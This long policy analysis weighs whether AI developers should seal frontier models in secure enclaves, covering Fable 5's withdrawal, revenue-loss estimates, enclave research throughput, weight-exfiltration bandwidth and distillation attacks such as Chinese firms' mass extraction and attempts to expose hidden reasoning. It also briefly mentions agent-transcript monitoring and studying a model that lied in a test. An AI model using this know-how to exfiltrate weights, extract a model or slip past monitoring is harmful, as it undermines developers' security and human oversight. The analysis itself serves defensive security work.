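On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said the ban left it no choice but to disable both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed on sale. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

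For those 18 days, Anthropic's customers were in roughly the position that a sealed enclave would put them in. They could buy the next model down or go elsewhere. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison collected. Zhao reports that the withdrawal noticeably slowed growth in June but gives no figure. The monthly totals also don't show how many customers switched to Opus 4.8, turned to a rival or waited.

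If revenue grew evenly from May to July, Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion in June, or $2.8 billion over the 18 days. If Fable 5 had earned the 8 to 13 per cent share it reached in July, customers would have spent $220 million to $360 million on it. If they all did the same work with Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic lost $110 million to $180 million, at most about 1.6 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

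That is a small loss, but the withdrawal was an easy test. The model was three days old, so nobody had come to depend on it. Subscribers were getting it at no extra cost until June 22, so much of its early use brought in no additional money. Anthropic also told customers it was working to restore access as soon as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. Most of them could not switch to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI offered it only to approved partners until July. A permanent seal would give rivals time to win over customers looking for alternatives.

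Sol's general release in July gives some idea of what a strong new model can earn. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35 per cent since the start of the quarter, an increase of roughly $10 billion, to more than $40 billion. The Financial Times credited the GPT-5.6 launch with lifting the company after a slow start to the year. Sol came out with two other models, and some of the growth would have happened without any of them, so $10 billion is too high an estimate for Sol alone. Still, the increase is a reason not to read too much into Anthropic's mild June.

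### Putting a number on the loss

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

**loss = R · s · [d + (1 − d) · p]**

R is the company's annual revenue, and s is the share that comes from the top model. When the company withholds that model, it loses a fraction d of the spending on it. The customers responsible for the rest switch to the derivative and reduce their spending by a proportion p.

Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it from its best model, and then withholds that model. If 30 per cent of the $40 billion goes to rivals, the company loses $12 billion. If the customers who stay pay half as much, it also loses half of the remaining $28 billion, for a total loss of $26 billion a year.

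For Anthropic, R comes from its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Ramp's data put s at about 11 per cent for Fable 5, and the list prices of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest a p of 50 per cent. There is no good figure for d, so the table shows results for several values.

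| What the company withholds | R | s | d | p | Annual loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented company's best model | $100bn | 40% | 30% | 50% | $26bn | 26% |
| Fable 5, and few customers leave | $67.8bn | 11% | 10% | 50% | $4.1bn | 6% |
| Fable 5, and more leave | $67.8bn | 11% | 30% | 50% | $4.8bn | 7% |
| Fable 5, and half leave | $67.8bn | 11% | 50% | 50% | $5.6bn | 8% |
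| Fable 5 and every Opus model | $67.8bn | 69.5% | 30% | 50% | $31bn | 45% |

The 69.5 per cent in the last row is Ramp's October figure for the top models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is only a guide to Anthropic's own position. The row shows that the loss depends far more on which models the company seals than on how many customers leave. Withholding Fable 5 would have been a setback, but withholding every model of roughly Opus quality would have changed the kind of business Anthropic was.

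Cheaper models catch up so quickly that a company might have to seal them too within months, and s would rise each time.

Anthropic also risks losing some revenue by enforcing its existing rules. EconoTimes reports that customers Anthropic had caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned that stricter enforcement could affect sales, but did not say when or by how much.

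#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that customers who lose access to the top model withdraw only the money they spent on it. But a large customer might prefer to buy all its models from the supplier with the best one. If Anthropic withheld Fable 5 and lost a tenth of its other sales as a result, that would cost it another $6 billion a year, more than the direct loss in any of the three Fable rows.

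Anthropic's customers could leave fairly easily. The company bills about 80 per cent of its revenue by usage, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of it, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offer other companies' models.

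Anthropic's third quarter may show what happens when a company's models seem to fall behind. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent in the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. It mentions Fable's data retention, users' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, as well as a possible seasonal dip. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Nobody has separated these causes, but if even a modest part of the slowdown came from customers preferring a rival's better model, the formula is too optimistic.

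Withholding the strongest model would also reduce costs, because a company that sells less of an expensive model needs fewer chips to serve it. In the third quarter, Anthropic was buying extra computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones and were a main reason for its operating loss. Cutting back on those contracts would have offset some of the lost sales.

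The saving could matter because profits are much smaller than revenue. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, which is about $10 billion a year on revenue of $67.8 billion. If Anthropic lost $4.8 billion in sales and saved nothing, it would lose nearly half of that profit. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and will owe that money whether or not it sells its best model. A developer with commitments on that scale would find it hard to give up sales for long unless the sealed model's research earned the money back.

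### If rivals withhold their models too

How many customers leave depends on what else they can buy. If a rival of the invented company with $100 billion in revenue keeps selling a model as good as the sealed one, perhaps 60 per cent of the spending on the top model goes elsewhere, and the company's loss rises from $26 billion to $32 billion. If every leading developer withholds its best model, the derivative may be the best model anyone can buy, so the company can charge more for it. If only 5 per cent of the spending then goes elsewhere and the rest falls by a fifth, the company loses $9.6 billion.

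These values are guesses, but it is fairly safe to say that every company loses less if all of them withhold. Once the others have withheld their top models, however, each company has an incentive to sell its own, because it would be the only one on the market. Customers can switch within days, as the uptake of Opus 5 showed, so the first company to do this could gain a lot before the others responded.

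Such an arrangement gets harder to sustain as more companies join the market. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 per cent, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that puts more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Businesses can also turn to cheap open models, which anyone can download. Even if the leading American companies all withheld their best models, these alternatives would limit the prices of their derivatives.

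A government could apply the restriction to every company, which the government's June directive did not do. Anthropic complained that other companies' public models, including GPT-5.5, could be made to do much the same thing as Fable 5 but faced no such controls. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own and wants the whole industry to move together. The revenue figures give a company the same reason not to seal its best model alone. A rule covering only American developers would remove much of their risk of losing customers to one another, but they could still lose customers to foreign companies.

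## Whether AI research can run inside the seal, and how many copies it needs

A sealed model can make up for the lost sales only if its developer can do good research with it inside the enclave. Running enough copies should be fairly easy, since one building can hold thousands. It is harder to get the copies' work to the experiments and people that need it without opening a connection large enough for thieves to steal the model through. Nobody yet knows how much the security rules would slow research.

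### How much research the models do now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributes to the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude grader rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone.

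Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading is the highest grade short of working alone. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. Claude did the grading, so any bias in how it judges its own contribution would affect the index. The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

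METR tried to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

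In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7 times, which is roughly 2 raised to the power 0.8. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The project now expects that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

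Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier METR study | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Employees' own estimates | 4 times, on average |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | All the labour in AI research | 1.7 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Overall progress, from AI alone | 1.7 times |
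| METR, November 2026 | Overall progress, from all causes | About 2 times |

The AI Futures Project collected the first three in August. METR thought its own coding figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

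Faster labour does not speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of Greenblatt's to show this:

**progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45**

Doubling both research labour, human or AI (L), and the computing power available for research (C) doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. Making progress 1.7 times as fast through labour alone would take 2.6 times as much labour. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more chips for experiments too. Once he allows for that, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

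An enclave would therefore need to give its researchers plenty of computing power for experiments as well as access to the strongest model.

### Where the chips go

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If the company moved all its research onto a sealed network, most of its chips would have to move too.

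Fewer of them would need direct access to the strongest model's weights. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its research computing during one week in July, and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research takes two thirds of all computing, the AI-driven part would be about 8 per cent of the total. The strongest model would also have to be trained inside a Weight Enclave, but experiments on small models could run on the wider SL5 Network.

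None of these figures separates the largest training runs from small experiments, so they don't show how big the innermost zone would have to be. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job by type, which would help estimate this. Their example split of 64 per cent for research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent for customers is invented.

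Whatever the right size for the site, a company could outgrow it quickly. At the growth rate reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), a site that held all of one year's research could hold about a quarter of the next year's, if research kept the same share of spending and a dollar bought the same amount of computing. Better chips would ease the shortage, but a shielded building takes years to plan and is hard to extend.

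### Counting the replicas

Suppose the sealed model's weights take up 2 TB and each replica runs on 16 chips. Every chip then holds 125 GB of weights, and needs some spare memory for work in progress. A site with 100,000 chips could hold:

**100,000 ÷ 16 = 6,250 replicas**

An AI agent is a model working through a long task with little supervision, and each replica can serve several agents at once. If the company ran 100,000 agents, each replica would serve 16. Giving half the chips to training would leave 3,125 replicas serving 32 agents each. This might slow each agent a little, but the load would still be light compared with that of a busy public service.

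That is probably more agents than Anthropic runs today, so the example leaves room for growth. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, or about 370 a second. How often each agent makes a decision isn't known. At one decision every ten seconds, about 3,700 agents would have been working at any moment, and at one a minute, about 22,000.

A thief needs only one copy of the model, so running 6,250 copies in the same building adds little risk beyond that of the first few. The copies all share one exit, so their number doesn't change how long it takes to send out the weights. Copying a little of the model from each of many servers, as the spies in *AI 2027* did, would not help, because all the pieces would have to leave over the same slow line.

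Each additional site adds risk because it has its own exit, guards and local staff. A single forgotten copy outside the enclave would be worse still. Thiergart said in 2025 that companies sometimes still kept weights on their researchers' own hardware. A thief who stole a laptop holding the model would not need to reach any of the 6,250 replicas or get around the limit on outgoing data.

The number of replicas affects how many people go inside. If 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, working in a guarded zone where two authorised people must be present. A company could reduce those visits by leaving broken machines in place until it had enough to repair together, though some chips would sit idle in the meantime. It could also run more agents on each replica. At 100 agents per replica, 100,000 agents would need only 1,000 replicas and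 16,000 chips.

### Can the output stay inside?

The agents' output is a bigger problem than the number of copies. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, and a token takes up 4 bytes as plain text:

**100,000 agents × 50 tokens × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 TB a day**

This is more than the 1 TB a day allowed for a mass-market service in the earlier example. If all of it had to leave the enclave, removing the customers would not have made the model any harder to steal. A thief using the whole of an allowance that large could copy out the 2 TB model in about 28 hours.

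The enclave keeps its advantage only if nearly all of this text stays inside. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens as more of it leaves.

| Share of the agents' output that leaves | Data leaving per day | Days to copy out a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.7 TB | 1.2 |
| 10% | 173 GB | 12 |
| 1% | 17 GB | 116 |
| 0.06% | 1 GB | 2,000 |

If 1 GB could leave the enclave each day, each agent could send out 10 kilobytes of the 17 megabytes it writes. Those 10 kilobytes would hold about 1,700 words, enough for a daily report.

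Anthropic's monitoring suggests that people need to see very little of what agents write. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look and passes roughly the 50 most serious to human reviewers. In an enclave, the same software could run beside the agents and send out only those 50 or so transcripts.

Experiments are harder to keep inside. An agent improving a training method has to write code, run it, read the results and try again. The draft standard's *Security Architecture Overview* places these experiments outside the Weight Enclaves. The results can come back freely, but every program has to go out through the narrow exit before it can run.

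If programs and commands made up 1 per cent of the agents' output, the exit would have to carry 17 GB a day. Tenfold compression, which Rinberg and colleagues achieved on ordinary chat, would reduce this to 1.7 GB and restore a delay of more than three years. Nobody has published the real percentage, and it may well be much higher than 1 per cent for coding agents. The company could send out short plans for weaker models to turn into code, but then its strongest model would not be writing the code.

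Running the experiments inside the enclave would remove the traffic but conflict with the rule on signed code, which exists because an unchecked program running beside the weights might steal them. The design can restrict either which programs run inside or how many go out, and both restrictions slow an automated researcher.

A somewhat looser limit might be tolerable, because data leaving a Weight Enclave arrives on another network with no outside connection. A thief would still have to get it out of there, perhaps on a drive. But the draft's *Threat Model* also lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a thief could use them to train an imitation.

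### What the rules would slow down

Requiring signed code would hinder research most when it needs the model's weights. A team inventing a better training method could try it on small models outside the enclave, but a team trying to find out why the strongest model lied in a test might need to look inside that model, and would have to wait for approval each time it changed its tools. Safety research could therefore suffer more than you would expect from its small share of computing.

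If agents wrote the code, people could not approve it fast enough. If one in a thousand of the agent decisions at Anthropic in August had produced a new program for the enclave, staff would have had to test and sign more than 30,000 programs a day. The company would need to automate the checks, which would give an intruder a strong reason to attack the checking software.

Losing live internet access is probably easier to manage. Researchers and agents constantly look up documentation, papers and software, but the company can keep large local copies and add screened updates. OpenAI already runs its frontier training without live internet access. Engineers on isolated networks have usually had to give up the latest online AI tools, but an AI developer could run its own best model inside the enclave.

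Staff would notice the limits on where they can work more. Because every remote office must meet the full standard, a researcher could not log in from home or a hotel. The draft also requires every place where someone can use the SL5 Network to be inside a Red Zone, where only custodians, the most heavily vetted staff, may go without an escort. Taken literally, this means a company with 500 researchers would have to vet them all to that level or provide escorts for those it did not. If none were custodians and each escort could accompany ten people, it would need 50 escorts. The company could build more offices for staff abroad, but any researcher it could not vet would need an escort there too.

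The restrictions would go further if the company also tried to protect its research methods. RAND's 2026 study of research secrets recommends compartmentalisation, so that staff learn only what their work requires. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect limits on remote work, travel, communication and ordinary research practices. A researcher who has solved a problem might not be allowed to tell another team still working on it. A company could avoid many of these restrictions by protecting only the weights, but Lifland and colleagues warn that China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for an AI that outdoes human researchers, and maybe the weights too.

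The limit on outgoing data also constrains training one model across several sites, because the update that two sites exchange can be about as large as the model. Sending a 2 TB update through a 1 GB daily limit would take 2,000 days, whereas machines training together might exchange one every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. The couriers in the draft's speculative alternative would deliver one a day. The drafters are thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive. Sites could generate attempts separately for a while, but with a daily exchange they would work from an outdated copy of the model much of the time.

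The SL5 Task Force says it has taken competitive pressure and the speed of innovation into account, and Thiergart and colleagues call for "productivity-optimised" standards. But no developer has run frontier research under the draft's rules, so how much they would hinder research is still a guess.

### A slower lead or a stolen one

A rough calculation shows how much the seal could slow research before the slowdown set the company back more than the theft it prevents. Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rivals by eight months (analysts in 2025 estimated seven to ten), and a theft of the weights would erase the whole lead. Research is slower inside the seal, so the company loses some of that lead every year whether or not anyone tries to steal the model.

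The first three rows of the table use Tadepalli's formula to calculate lost progress from lost labour and experiments. The fourth row covers the case where the rules make AI assistance useless and the company loses the whole 1.7-fold speed-up. The last column shows how far the seal would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft to make up for the lost progress.

| Effect of the security rules | Pace of research | Progress lost in a year | Cut in yearly theft risk needed |
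|---|---|---|---|
| People and agents get 10% less done | 94% | 0.7 months | 8 percentage points |
| People and agents get 30% less done | 82% | 2.1 months | 27 points |
| The same 30%, and 20% less computing for experiments | 74% | 3.1 months | 38 points |
| The company loses all help from AI | 59% | 4.9 months | 62 points |

If a state would almost certainly steal an unsealed model within a year, a seal that usually worked would be worth even a fairly large slowdown. If the chance of theft were only 10 per cent, even a perfect seal would be worth the slowdown only in the first row of the table. The case for the enclave therefore depends on keeping the rules light enough for AI agents to work well, and on the risk of theft, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate with much confidence.

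The calculation probably understates the harm from theft in one way. A thief who took a model that speeds up research would also get the speed-up, and might then overtake the company. The thief would need enough chips to do this, because the model would be much less useful without experiments to run. By Tadepalli's formula, a country with a quarter of the company's computing power and the same labour would progress at 54 per cent of the company's pace.

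The calculation also ignores American competitors. If they don't seal their models, they gain on the company by the full amount of the slowdown each year, and preventing a Chinese theft doesn't offset that. A rule that applied to all American companies would spread the burden more evenly, but it would slow the whole country's research relative to China's.

A company could get a first estimate of the slowdown without building an enclave. It could have a few research teams work under the draft's rules for some months, with signed code, no internet and a tight limit on what their agents send out, while similar teams worked normally. METR's criticisms of staff surveys suggest the company should compare finished work rather than ask the teams how much slower they felt. The trial would also show what share of the agents' output has to leave.

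## Whether distillation gives the sealed model away

Even if the seal protects the weights perfectly, others could still obtain much of the sealed model's ability. If the developer distills the sealed model into the smaller models it sells, some of that ability ends up on commercial servers. A thief could steal the smaller models' weights from there, or a rival could pose as a customer and train its own model on their answers. Experiments suggest that rivals can copy narrow skills and test scores fairly easily this way, but have more trouble copying the ability to complete long, unfamiliar tasks.

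### How one model learns from another

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a training program shows the same text to a strong model (the teacher) and a weaker one (the student). It compares their probabilities at each point and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The program tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

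**L = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)]**

P(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v, Q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the models' vocabulary. The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Suppose a sentence begins "The hunter saw a", and the teacher gives "deer", "fox" and "bear" probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A student that gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a loss of about 0.085. Hinton and his co-authors also evened out both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that the unlikely words counted for more.

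Outsiders usually see only the words the teacher writes, so they train the student to predict those words instead. If the teacher wrote the token w, the loss is:

**L = −ln Q(w)**

If the teacher wrote "deer", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for "deer". This one sentence doesn't show that the teacher gave "fox" twice the probability of "bear". The student would need many of the teacher's answers to work that out. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) calls a teacher that gives out only text a "black box". According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most of what people now call distillation is training on a black box's answers, because companies that sell access to their models don't expose what the original method needs.

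The developer has both models, so it can use either method inside the enclave, but it then has to get the derivative out. At 1 GB a day, a 200 GB derivative would take 200 days to send, so staff would presumably carry it out on a drive, and somebody would have to check that the drive didn't hold the sealed model instead. The developer could also send out training text and make the derivative elsewhere. A million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 GB, which would take 40 days to send, or four days with tenfold compression.

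### Three leaks

The sealed model's ability can reach a rival by three routes, and the limits on each are different.

| Leak | What the rival gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the derivative's weights | Everything the derivative can do | How good the derivative is |
| Customers train a model on the derivative's answers | Part of what the derivative can do | How good the derivative is, how many answers they collect, and their own chips and engineers |
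| Approved users train a model on the sealed model's answers | Part of what the sealed model can do | The number of users, their quotas and the limit on outgoing data |

A company that seals its best model but sells a smaller one distilled from it accepts the risk that the smaller model will be stolen, since it sits on ordinary servers. It is harder to prevent a rival from training its own model on the outputs, because that needs no break-in. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the result depends partly on how many outputs the rival can get from the teacher (the model being copied) and partly on how much computing power it has to train on them.

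The limit on outgoing data greatly restricts the third leak. At 4 bytes a token, a limit of 1 GB a day lets out about 250 million tokens, so an approved user with 1 per cent of it could collect 2.5 million a day. At that rate, a dishonest user would need almost 22 years to collect as many tokens of example answers as were used to train Olmo 3, an open model (about 20 billion). But collecting 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take only four days, and those answers may be enough to copy one narrow skill.

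So far, gating seems to have discouraged this kind of copying. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that seven Chinese companies ran distillation campaigns against Anthropic's public models, but that Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The companies may simply have preferred easier targets.

Collecting a model's answers gives a rival much less than stealing its weights would. A thief with the weights escapes the developer's quotas and filters, and can read the model's exact probabilities and use them to make more models through the better form of distillation. A rival with only the answers has to supply its own starting model, and learns mainly from answers to the questions it thought to ask.

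Imitation also has a weakness on long tasks. The student is trained on how the teacher handles the situations the teacher gets into, but the student's own mistakes can lead it into situations where it has no example to follow. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses this to argue that a copy can come close to the original's benchmark scores without learning to recover from errors. If that's right, published scores make imitators look closer to the original than they are.

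### How much ability gets across

The first serious attempts to copy ChatGPT mostly copied its fluent, confident style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the copies had gained little or nothing on tasks the training answers didn't cover well. Using a better base model helped more than collecting more answers.

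Two years later, DeepSeek had much more success distilling its reasoning model R1. The company trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's full written reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 79.8 for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead, it reached only 47 per cent. The conditions favoured distillation, because DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning. The leading American companies now try to hide their models' reasoning.

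In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Apple researchers Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues used the probability-matching method to train teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They could predict a student's performance from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the quality of its teacher. A better teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which it made a small student worse. With enough text and computing power, a student did just as well without a teacher. So distillation is mainly a shortcut, and should be worth most to a company short of chips.

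Most experiments from 2026 use small student models, and their results vary a lot with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Training | School word problems | Harder maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini | 51.8% | 12.1% |
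| Worked answers from Claude | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Some of the large gain on word problems may have been in format, since the untrained model's score of below 1 per cent suggests that it could barely set out an answer. On the harder problems, training on worked answers raised the student's score by at most 5 points over training on final answers alone.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5.2's chat model to teach a student model with 4 billion parameters. With the best method, the student's scores on four competition maths exams rose by 21 to 41 points, from 24 to 65 per cent on one. It gained less than 2 points on three other tests, which covered science, health and following instructions. An older method with the same teacher and training questions added only 2 to 7 points in maths. Two companies with the same stolen answers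 could therefore get very different results, depending on how they train their models.

A smaller model can learn a narrow skill from surprisingly few examples. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) had five frontier models score which sentences in 10,000 documents would hold readers' attention, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the combined scores. That model kept 90 per cent of the five models' advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best of them. A 150-million-parameter model kept only 63 per cent. But scoring sentences is a much narrower skill than running a research project, and we should not expect 10,000 examples to transfer the latter.

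Longer tasks seem to need more contact with the teacher. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models practised long tasks and could consult a stronger black-box model. When later tested alone, a student scored 59.8 if its own attempts had been graded during training, 55.4 if it had imitated the answers it received, and 47.5 if it had practised and consulted without any distillation. On outside coding tests, a student with 9 billion parameters came within 0.3 points of a model with 35 billion. The larger model was not its teacher, so this doesn't show that the student caught up with its teacher.

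Anthropic reports that in its own research, a student model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training answers contained little about either, apparently because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic didn't publish the details. If the finding holds, a company can't be sure that leaving dangerous subjects out of the training text will make a derivative safe, and a rival could gain some of those abilities by training a model on answers to ordinary programming questions.

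### Extraction on a large scale

Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of rivals copying a model without permission. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. They mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

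The campaigns then grew. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP. The September report gives much larger totals, which partly overlap with June's. The table gives daily averages to make the different periods easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
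|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant to help build its training systems.

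Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, as SCSP points out. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it supports American export controls, which it says distillation undermines. In June, China's state-run Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back. Tian isn't neutral either, since Anthropic's September report named SenseTime as one of the seven companies.

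#### Did it help them much?

People argue more about how much the copying helped than about whether it happened. In February, Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. In its view, that could noticeably improve a model, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. DeepSeek's traffic over two weeks in July was about 80 times larger, so the February assessment of DeepSeek no longer applies. If Alibaba's exchanges were the length Interconnects assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than Olmo 3's 20 billion.

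The number of copied answers is still a poor guide to how much they help. Nathan Lambert, the newsletter's author, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that they help most at an early stage, when a company is teaching its model a new subject. About a million good examples are usually enough for this. The company then has to improve the model through reinforcement learning, which requires huge numbers of the model's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the work. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

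*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on copied answers gives a model a very good start but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that there is strong evidence Chinese companies distil American models, but that this is far from the only factor in their progress.

The US government disagrees. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' work. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but some of what they did publish is doubtful. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both came out more than six months after R1. Perhaps they meant later updates to R1 and V3.

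The agencies also say Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Lambert thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on K3. The only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's September report is Zhipu's. On the published evidence, Lambert seems more likely to be right about K3, but the agencies' broader claim about the scale of the copying fits Anthropic's figures.

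### Making a model harder to copy

Companies start by hiding the model's reasoning, because a student model learns much more from reasoning than from answers alone. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning and keeps the original encrypted. But in *The Distillation Game*, the student still learned something from summaries, though less than from full reasoning. Would-be copiers also try to trick the model into revealing its full reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different approach, and then scaled up the few that worked. Newer training methods try to do without the reasoning. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes students that learn from a frontier model's actions, such as which software tools it used, without access to its reasoning.

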